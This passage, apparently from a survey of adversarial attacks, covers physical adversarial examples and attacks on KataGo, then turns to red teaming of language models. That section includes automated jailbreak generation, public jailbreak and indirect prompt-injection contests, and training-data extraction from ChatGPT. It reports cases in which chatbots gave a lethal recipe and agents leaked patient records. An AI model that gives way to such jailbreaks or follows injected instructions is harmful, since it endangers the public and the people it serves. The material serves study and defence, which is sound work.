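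Two later projects use similar loops without the target's gradients. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks, and keeps each change only if the program's score improves. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies automated research to AI agents in commercial use. It allows only one attack on each new test case, so a method can't succeed on those cases by trial and error.

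These results weaken Tramèr's claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The claim was about fixed attack programs, and an agent that reads the results and rewrites its own code can do some of the tailoring that Tramèr's team did by hand. *Claudini* proposes running such an agent as the minimum test for any new defence. A person could still break a defence that survives this test, as happened with the 29 combinations in Nasr's comparison, although the search attack in that comparison could not rewrite its own code.

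## Trials with physical objects and against game-playing systems

In the attacks on image classifiers described so far, the attacker alters a file and feeds it straight to the network. An attacker who alters a real object has less control, because the camera may photograph it from any distance or angle, in any light. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some adversarial pictures still fool a network after being printed and photographed with a phone, but in their tests the phone faced the page almost squarely. Other researchers soon found that such pictures often stopped fooling networks when the viewpoint changed slightly.

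### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the changes of viewpoint into the search itself. Their method is expectation over transformation, the same averaging of gradients over random changes that later broke randomised defences. The attacker first chooses a range of conditions the object might meet. Each random draw t from that range is a simulated view, such as a rotation combined with a change of size and lighting. If x is the original, x′ the altered version and z the label the attacker wants, the search maximises

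average over t of [ log P(z | t(x′)) − λ · D(t(x′), t(x)) ]

P is the probability the network gives to z. D measures how different the two views look, on a colour scale designed to match human perception, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. The program draws new views at each step.

The logarithm favours changes that work from every angle. For example, a pattern that gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side has an average log probability of −2.31. A pattern that gives 0.60 from both angles scores −0.51, so the search selects it, although its probability from the front is lower.

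For a solid object, x is the coloured texture wrapped around the shape. In a given pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, or t(x) = Mx + b. The program can therefore trace the gradient back through the weights M to the texture. It recomputes M and b for every new pose. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and colour-printing errors for the objects they meant to print.

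They tested the method on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with randomly chosen target labels:

| Test | Views of each item | Given the target label | Given the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 solid objects, simulated | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| 3D-printed turtle (target "rifle") | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| 3D-printed baseball (target "espresso") | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

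The network recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. The adversarial turtle was about as effective as the average simulated object, and the baseball was much less effective. Results for the simulated objects varied widely, so two prints are too few to estimate how much of the effect is lost in manufacture. An attack that must work despite shifts and changes of size as well as rotation generally needs a larger, more visible change.

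### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked full-sized road signs. They suspected that simulated views would miss some physical effects, so they combined them with real photographs of signs taken from different distances and angles. Their search looks for the change r that minimises

λ‖M·r‖ + N(r) + average over photographs xᵢ of [ L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·r)), z) ]

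Here M is a mask that confines the change to part of the sign, since an attacker can't control the background. N(r) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and Tᵢ turns and scales the change to match the sign in photograph i. To place the mask, Eykholt and colleagues first searched over the whole sign with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, and noted where the changes were concentrated. They then repeated the search with a mask shaped like graffiti over those areas.

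They built two classifiers. One knew 17 common US signs and was 91 per cent accurate. The other had learned German signs, with US Stop signs substituted for the German ones, and was 95.7 per cent accurate. The stationary test photographed each Stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, a phone on a car filmed the sign from about 250 feet away until the car passed it, at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that received the attacker's chosen speed-limit label:

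| Change to the Stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign, subtly altered | US | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers in an abstract pattern | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti words | US | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers in an abstract pattern | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti-word stickers failed five times, all at 5 or 10 feet, and in four of those cases the classifier still labelled the sign "Stop". They worked in every position at 15 feet or more.

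A car would probably combine the answers from several frames before acting. If the attack succeeded on 84.8 per cent of frames, and each frame were independent, a majority vote over five frames would still produce the attacker's label about 97 per cent of the time. However, successive frames look alike, so their errors tend to occur together and the real figure could be quite different.

In the main tests, the researchers cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it in the same way each time. With partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the intended label less often, in 70 per cent of cases on the US classifier and 60 per cent on the German one. The classifiers were still wrong in 90 and 100 per cent of cases respectively, and any wrong label could be dangerous.

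A car also has to find the sign before it can classify it, using a detector that locates and labels objects in a whole scene. Another group gave its result in the title of its reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues answered within months that an improved version of their method could fool a detector called YOLO. Neither group tested a vehicle's control system. The drive-by trial is good evidence that a classifier's error can persist at real distances and in daylight, but it doesn't show that a car would have driven through the junction.

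*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) attacked the camera instead of the sign, using a sticker of small dots that a person looking at the camera would hardly notice.

### A patch for any scene

The turtle and the road signs each needed a pattern computed for that object. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a single sticker that an attacker can put into any scene, a universal perturbation confined to a small area. The sticker did not have to be hard to see. Brown and colleagues chose its pattern to maximise the average log probability of the target label over random photographs and random positions, sizes and rotations of the sticker.

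Brown and colleagues showed the network VGG16 a photograph of a banana on a table, and it answered "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When they laid the printed patch next to the banana, the answer became "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. In digital tests on 400 random images at each patch size, the patch produced the answer "toaster" far more often than a picture of a real toaster pasted in the same way. Brown and colleagues think the patch works because networks trained to give one label per picture learn to name the most striking thing in it.

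*Adversarial Patch* (2017) reports no success rate for its printed sticker, which transferred to other systems less well than the digital version. On a phone app it had not been trained against, the sticker worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. The paper also advises keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) notes that a striking "toaster" patch can't override the other objects in a picture when a system labels each object separately. It therefore designs patches specifically for detectors and places them away from the objects they are meant to affect.

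### Training an opponent for KataGo

In a board game, the attacker can only make legal moves, not alter pixels. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. They try to surround territory, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and it learned by playing millions of games against itself. During a game it also looks ahead, and it plays better the more positions, which programmers call visits, it examines per move.

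Wang's team chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Go is a contest by nature, so self-play should already punish obvious weaknesses. They trained an opposing program as follows:

1. Give the opponent a network with random weights.
2. Have it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, and train it only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
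3. When the opponent looks ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once it wins often enough, replace KataGo with a later version, and eventually let KataGo look further ahead.

This required running KataGo's network on any chosen position, but not seeing its weights or gradients.

The first opponent was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

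They repeated the training against the corrected program and got a different attack. The new opponent induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the whole ring. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing spent on KataGo. Its win rates against KataGo without the added rule were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
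| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on a good home computer. Looking further ahead helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

### How people copied the attack

The opponent beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but is itself a bad Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat the opponent twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. According to the project's page *Human games*, the match was slightly unfair because the opponent chose its moves by predicting that Wang would play like KataGo.

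Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied records of the opponent's games, then used the same strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a public Go server. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Against Leela Zero, a separate program, Pelrine won six of nine games at 4,096 visits and another game at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

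The trained opponent did much worse against unfamiliar programs, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo while still predicting KataGo's moves. A person who understood the strategy could adapt it to each program.

### Why a strong program had a simple blind spot

In the games KataGo lost, it typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later repair attempts, KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained that rings seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, and that they vary enormously in size, the space inside them and the groups around them. What KataGo learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well to rings, and self-play produces too few rings for it to learn about them separately.

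Suppose that a ring of stones decides one self-play game in 10,000 and that KataGo misjudges every one. Correcting the fault would change the result of at most 0.01 per cent of games, so the fault would have no noticeable effect on training or on the average win rate. But an opponent that could bring about a ring in nearly every game would beat KataGo almost every time. Self-play is unlikely to produce such an opponent, because both sides have the same fault and neither has learned to exploit it.

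An early repair supports this account. According to *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo began playing a few tenths of a percent of its training games from positions that already contained rings. Within two months, the network's judgement of many such positions had changed dramatically, which suggests that rings had been much rarer in its training before the change.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

The repair stopped the original attack. By May 2023, the opponent that had beaten the old KataGo lost all 50 games against a repaired version using only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, with about 50 per cent more computing, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

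In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair over a longer period, along with two others. In one, for nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas, with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might be unable to follow a long ring.

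| Repair | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| More attack positions added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same version | Ring, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
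| Same version | Ring, separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer program won two of three games against professionals, but the same kind of attack beat it. Convolution is therefore not the cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. According to its training log, the KataGo project began moving its self-play to transformers in August 2026. The attack's success against a transformer gives little reason to expect this move to fix the weakness unless something else about the training changes.

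In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would normally recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the repetition rule was in force. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it.

The repairs made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 per cent to 27 per cent when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The separately trained opponent in the table never won more than 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Blocking any one known attack also took relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues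 think defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. None of their three repairs came close to achieving this, even though a person can teach a beginner to avoid the ring.

### What real attackers use

Many researchers doubt that experiments like these represent real threats. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) looked for a security problem in which the attacker needs an imperceptible change and found no compelling one. According to a summary of its argument in *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), attackers usually only need to keep a message readable or avoid looking suspicious. Spammers misspell words, and someone uploading a pirated film can crop or rotate it because viewers will still recognise it. A vandal can hang a branch in front of a Stop sign to make a car miss it, and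 a driver can smear mud on the number plate to avoid a traffic camera.

Spam and malware are established attacks, but the branch and the mud are guesses about what an attacker would find easiest. A test cited in the summary supports the view that crude methods work. Researchers tried ten random shifts and rotations of each image and kept the worst, which reduced accuracy by 26 per cent on MNIST, 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 28 per cent on ImageNet, without using any gradient. Defences against tiny changes can even help a crude attacker if they lower ordinary accuracy, because the classifier then fails on more unaltered images.

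Eykholt, the lead researcher on the road-sign study, later criticised the field for assuming that attackers have too much access. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examined a 2023 attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attack assumed that a doctor or nurse could see the detector's weights and all or part of the access log. An average week's log contained 82,498 requests. Thirty per cent of that is 24,749, but a doctor seeing 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of only 140. The requests meant to disguise the theft escaped detection 100 per cent of the time when the attacker had the whole log, and 25 per cent when the attacker had only part of it. A member of the hospital's technical staff might have the necessary access, but could probably bypass the detector altogether.

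Eykholt and colleagues also object that researchers test a model without the system around it. An attacker normally has to probe a system before exploiting it, and the thousands of strange queries this takes look nothing like ordinary use. In many applications, simple monitoring could block the attacker at that stage. Under the usual rules for adaptive attacks, defenders get no credit for such monitoring.

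Monitoring would not have stopped the attack on KataGo, because anyone can download the program and train against a private copy. People could also use the attack without the access that its inventors had. Pelrine worked from game records, and the same strategy beat programs whose weights Wang's team had never used. The hospital example shows that a published attack may be impractical, but an attack can still be realistic even if researchers had extensive access when they developed it.

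### What a worst case reveals about learning

Worst-case tests can also be worthwhile when no attacker is likely to appear. Nobody stands to gain much by beating a Go program, but the attack showed that KataGo had not learned a general rule for when a group of stones is safe. Players had used and studied KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. They investigated the failure by comparing the network's internal activity on a position containing a ring of stones with its activity on a nearly identical position, where changing one stone had broken the ring. The activity began to differ clearly at layer 26, in only a few channels, and training against ring positions altered the same channels.

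Researchers have since looked for ways to find such positions with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which game-playing agents blunder. It needs neither gradients nor a specially trained opponent.

How much a test reveals still depends on the choice of attack. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests whether a model that generates moves in a board game has learned the rules, by using sequences of legal moves to try to make it produce an illegal one. An attacker that steered the model directly towards an illegal move was always the strongest, usually by a wide margin. An earlier method did about as well as playing at random.

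A third attacker in the same study targeted a probe, a small separate model that reads the board position from the larger model's internal activity. This attacker was sometimes weaker than the mildest comparison method, which suggests that the position the probe recovers has little influence on whether the model's next move is legal. A probe that reads the board correctly therefore does not prove that the model uses that knowledge to play.

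## Competitions and organised red teaming of language models

Anyone who can type can attack a chatbot without gradients or a private copy of the model, so developers and governments can recruit ordinary people to look for failures before hostile users find them. They call this red teaming, after military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Programs now also do much of the searching.

An exercise usually produces a success rate, which depends on who attacked, what they had to achieve, who judged the replies and which attempts were counted. Organisers have made very different choices on all four.

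### Human attackers and attacking models

For the 2022 paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to talk to language models and draw out harmful replies on any subject they liked. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Workers then rated their own success from 0 to 4. The project collected 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed no such trend. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, so the data mostly reflect the ideas of a few dozen people.

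In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used a language model instead of human workers to write 500,000 questions for a chatbot. A classifier flagged offensive answers to about 3.7 per cent of them. Perez's team then used reinforcement learning to reward the questioning model whenever the classifier flagged a reply. The success rate rose above 40 per cent, but nearly four in five of the questions now contained the word "invisible" because the model was repeatedly exploiting the same weakness. A program that maximises its success rate can therefore find many failures of very few kinds.

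Red teaming now combines human testers with automated tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. When a chatbot refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the red team used its own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and the chatbot eventually gave a detailed recipe.

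Companies run such searches on a much larger scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one part of the company's automated search for jailbreaks took about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard graphics chip, or about 23 years if run on only one. This figure includes only the computing used by the model under attack. The attacking programs had access to the model's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards follow, which outsiders can't see. They found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI reported more than 700,000 hours for the earlier GPT-5.6, but the two figures may not cover the same work.

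### What counts as a success

Getting one offensive sentence out of a chatbot does little damage. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, focuses on universal jailbreaks. He describes these as recipes for consistently getting harmful, accurate information over the many exchanges a harmful project would need.

A jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse, so OpenAI asks its outside testers to show that a method gets the model to answer requests the company's rules forbid, and then measures how much of its skill the model keeps. Companies have not yet agreed on a scale for rating jailbreaks, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced work with other firms on a common system.

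Some contests ask entrants to make the model output an exact phrase, so a program can check whether they succeeded. With AI agents, organisers can check what the agent did, such as whether it sent a file to the wrong person. Harmful advice still needs a judge, usually another model or a panel of people.

Judging errors matter most when successes are rare. Suppose an attack works on 0.5 per cent of attempts, and the judge catches all of these but also counts 1 per cent of the failures as successes. The recorded rate is then 0.5 + 0.01 × 99.5 = 1.495 per cent, about three times the true rate. If half the attacks worked, the same judge would raise the recorded rate only from 50 to 50.5 per cent.

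### The main public competitions

| Event | People | Attempts | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 prompts | 3 models | Participants beat nine of ten levels |
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 | About 17,000 conversations | 8 models | About 15% of conversations succeeded |
| Anthropic's classifier challenge, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | 1 protected model | Four people passed all eight levels |
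| Gray Swan's agent challenge, spring 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million attacks | 22 models | About 62,000 successes |
| Gray Swan's indirect injection contest, late 2025 | 464 | 272,000 attacks | 13 models | 8,648 successes |

The table can't be used to tell whether models became safer, because its rows use different units. Even within one contest, the success rate can depend heavily on which prompts are counted. In HackAPrompt, run by Sander Schulhoff and colleagues, participants tried to make a model produce a set phrase or reveal a secret, with stricter defences at each level. In the practice area, 7.7 per cent of prompts worked, compared with 83.2 per cent of formal submissions, because people mostly submitted prompts that had already worked there. Nobody passed the final level, which accepted only emoji.

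The event at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, gave each visitor 50 minutes with models from eight companies, whose names the organisers hid. Besides jailbreaks, the 21 challenges included extracting a hidden credit card number, getting a model to insist that a wrong sum was correct, and getting it to invent a law or a historical event. Human graders checked participants' claims of success. Many successful methods looked like ordinary use, such as asking for a story or a role-play, or putting a false premise into a question. The models sometimes answered as if the premise were true. A mistaken user could cause the same error, so these results concern reliability as much as security.

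Anthropic's challenge tested its safety classifiers, which do the same job as a guard model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues describe a private test of an early version. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None succeeded. That version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive one and opened it to the public for a week, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons.

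Four people passed every level of the public test. One used a universal jailbreak, another used something close to one, and the other two used several separate tricks. Anthropic estimated the total effort at 3,700 hours and paid the winners $55,000. The public and private tests used different versions, so the private testers may not have missed anything, but the public result shows that a few thousand hours without a universal jailbreak on one version was weak evidence about the next.

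### Gray Swan's contests for AI agents

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs the largest series of public contests, on a website called the Arena. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that the first contest, in September 2024, targeted chatbots. He says open models from Chinese developers often failed within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to jailbreak, though skilled participants could usually do it within about a day.

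The company then turned to agents, which can send messages, edit files and spend money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a challenge held that year in which participants tried to make agents break the rules of a simulated workplace. In one example, a user talked a medical assistant into opening and disclosing another patient's records. Only about 3.4 per cent of the 1.8 million attacks worked, but nearly every agent broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 queries.

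Giving a model tools can also expose failures that a chat test misses. CyberScoop's interview with Fredrikson, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, describes a benchmark on which some models refused harmful requests in text but carried them out once they had tools. It also describes jailbreaks that transferred from small open models to leading commercial ones.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest in which participants could attack an AI agent only by hiding instructions in material it would read. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful without its final message giving the user any sign of this. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

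Each participant in this contest saw the models under different random names, so people could not all target a model with a reputation for weakness. Before counting attacks, the organisers removed exact copies used on the same model and task by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each text. Near-copies still counted separately, because changing one character produces a new fingerprint. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, to be fair to models that lack it, so they may behave differently in normal use.

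Gray Swan has since made the contest a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists five rounds between January and August 2026. On 20 October, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. The targets were agents running inside the software that customers use, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. Participants may use AI agents if a person supervises them, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. It also watches for agents breaking out of the simulated environment.

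### How success grows with effort

A model that resists 999 attacks in 1,000 sounds secure. If each try independently has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n tries works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success in n = 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chance reaches 50 per cent after 693 tries and 95 per cent after about 3,000. If a better defence cuts p to 0.0001, the chance of success in 1,000 tries falls to 9.5 per cent, but it is 63 per cent again after 10,000. An attacker facing a defence that is ten times better therefore needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success, and these are easy to automate.

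Real tries are not independent, which can raise or lower the attacker's success rate. One reason is that some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose 10 per cent of forbidden requests succeed on 1 per cent of tries and the rest never do. The average chance per try is still 0.1 per cent, but after 1,000 tries on each request the attacker has answers to only 10 per cent of them, rather than the 63 per cent expected if every request had the same chance. For a given average p, such differences always lower the share of targets that fall after many tries.

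In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), John Hughes and colleagues saw that some requests were much easier to jailbreak than others. Their attack sends the same request repeatedly with random changes to spelling and capitalisation. With up to 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 78 per cent of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A large share of requests succeeded within the first 100 tries, compared with the roughly 1.5 per cent expected if all requests had been equally hard. The remaining requests withstood many more tries.

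People also learn from failure, so a person's hundredth try is usually better than the first, and the simple formula may underestimate their chance of success. Contestants copy one another, so a thousand prompts based on one shared trick may contain only a few distinct ideas. A company that notices the attack can block the account, which reduces the chance of success on later tries to zero.

These effects make it risky to extrapolate a published success rate to more attempts than it covers. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally hard, 8.5 per cent would mean a 0.59 per cent chance per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 45 per cent of the time. If instead attacks always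 succeeded in 8.5 per cent of scenarios and never in the others, 100 attempts would do no better than 15. The true rate for 100 attempts is probably between 8.5 and 45 per cent, but it can't be calculated from the published rate alone.

The attacks in that benchmark also date from early 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to it. Even so, they showed a smaller improvement than OpenAI's own program, which resembles the one the company uses in training. On the internal test, the failure rate per query fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was about threefold. The two tests measure success differently, but the gap is what one would expect if a model learns to resist attacks like those used in its training better than unfamiliar ones.

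### Expert hours to find a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to jailbreak a system by how long its own specialists have to work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two leading systems released six months apart. Testers tried to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in each. The earlier system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known method worked. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new method. By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

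OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model, which worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks that an agent carries out over many steps. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's account, the institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the ones it received, but the institute expected further searching to turn up similar methods.

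The drop from seven hours to six does not mean that defences got worse, because one test concerned biology and the other hacking, and the time needed depends heavily on the subject. Davies said in a 2025 talk that one system took about five hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can retrain downloadable models to stop refusing, or switch off the classifiers around them.

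Each published time also comes from a single search, and search times vary a lot by luck. If the two systems in the trends report had been equally hard to break, and the testers had the same chance of success in every minute they worked, the later system would still have taken at least 40 times as long in about one in 41 comparisons. The later system was therefore probably harder to break, but the true ratio could be anything from about 1 to about 1,600. The best evidence of progress is that the old public method no longer worked.

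The increase in the time needed to break models does show that investment in safeguards can work. The institute found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with ability accounting for about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance between models. Companies that invested more in defences got better ones. The extra hours may deter casual attackers, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its specialists.

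The hours a specialist spends finding a jailbreak do not measure how safe the public is. The search may take a day, but once someone shares the method, a reader can use it in a minute. Automation also reduces the work of searching. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

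An attacker can also choose a weaker model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the cost in dollars of reliably getting help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. In July 2026 it compared four models under the same conditions. Getting this help from Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, while FAR.AI's attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round before launch. OpenAI had since blocked those, and the institute may have searched harder or in different places, so FAR.AI's result does not rule out that other attacks would work.

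Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its November 2026 models less resistant to jailbreaks than their predecessors. The company responded by making them refuse more high-risk requests, which partly solved the problem.

### Volunteers, prizes and moving targets

People who enter contests are not a random sample of attackers. The best performer in Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The wider community has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to take part, because attacking an agent demands more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. A falling success rate could therefore reflect stronger models, fewer skilled attackers or both. The relaunched Arena offers beginners' exercises and training certificates to attract more people. *Enhancing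 AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's effort to widen its own pool through an alliance with universities and regional experts.

Volunteers may also lack knowledge that a dangerous attacker would have. Contestants can tell when a model has started to answer a question about a pathogen, but few could tell whether the answer is right. A criminal group or a government could employ experts who can check the answer, and it has no competition deadline.

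A competition's prizes and scoring influence which attacks contestants try. HackAPrompt gave more points for shorter prompts, so participants had a reason to abandon long prompts that worked. Anthropic offered its largest reward for a universal jailbreak, which encouraged people to spend days on one general method. A contest that pays for each model broken favours a trick that works on many weak models over a difficult attack on one strong model. The strongest models may then look safer than they are, because people give up on them early. Organisers can partly correct for this by reporting how many skilled people tried each target, how long they spent and how many attempts they made.

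The model may also change before the test is over. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute reported its six-hour jailbreak, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Rerunning the old attack would have shown only that OpenAI had blocked that attack. OpenAI also fixed problems as testers reported them during private testing of GPT-6 Astra. Four outside organisations could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for how broadly it worked and how much of the model's skill it preserved.

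Reusing old attacks can exaggerate progress. OpenAI keeps a fixed set of prompts that its attacking programs wrote to defeat earlier models. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response 5.8 per cent of the time and Astra 97.3 per cent, both without the classifiers that protect them in normal use. OpenAI points out that Sol, the older model, scored low because the prompts were designed to break models like it. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that played no part in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorised the answers. But none of the prompts was an adaptive attack on Astra.

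## Attacks on systems in public use and how they were reported

Researchers who find a flaw in a product already in use must decide for themselves whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. Between 2022 and 2024, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, and different groups of colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, recovered part of a hosted OpenAI model, and showed how to poison public image datasets.

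### Training data from ChatGPT

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text, and it may memorise some passages word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls a passage extractable if someone who has never seen the training data can find a prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly.

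The researchers started with open models whose training data they could search. They gave each model random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and let it continue the text. Between 0.16 and 1.44 per cent of the resulting tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. With a version of the same method, the figure for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, was only 0.02 per cent. OpenAI had trained it to answer like an assistant, so it replied to the snippet instead of continuing it.

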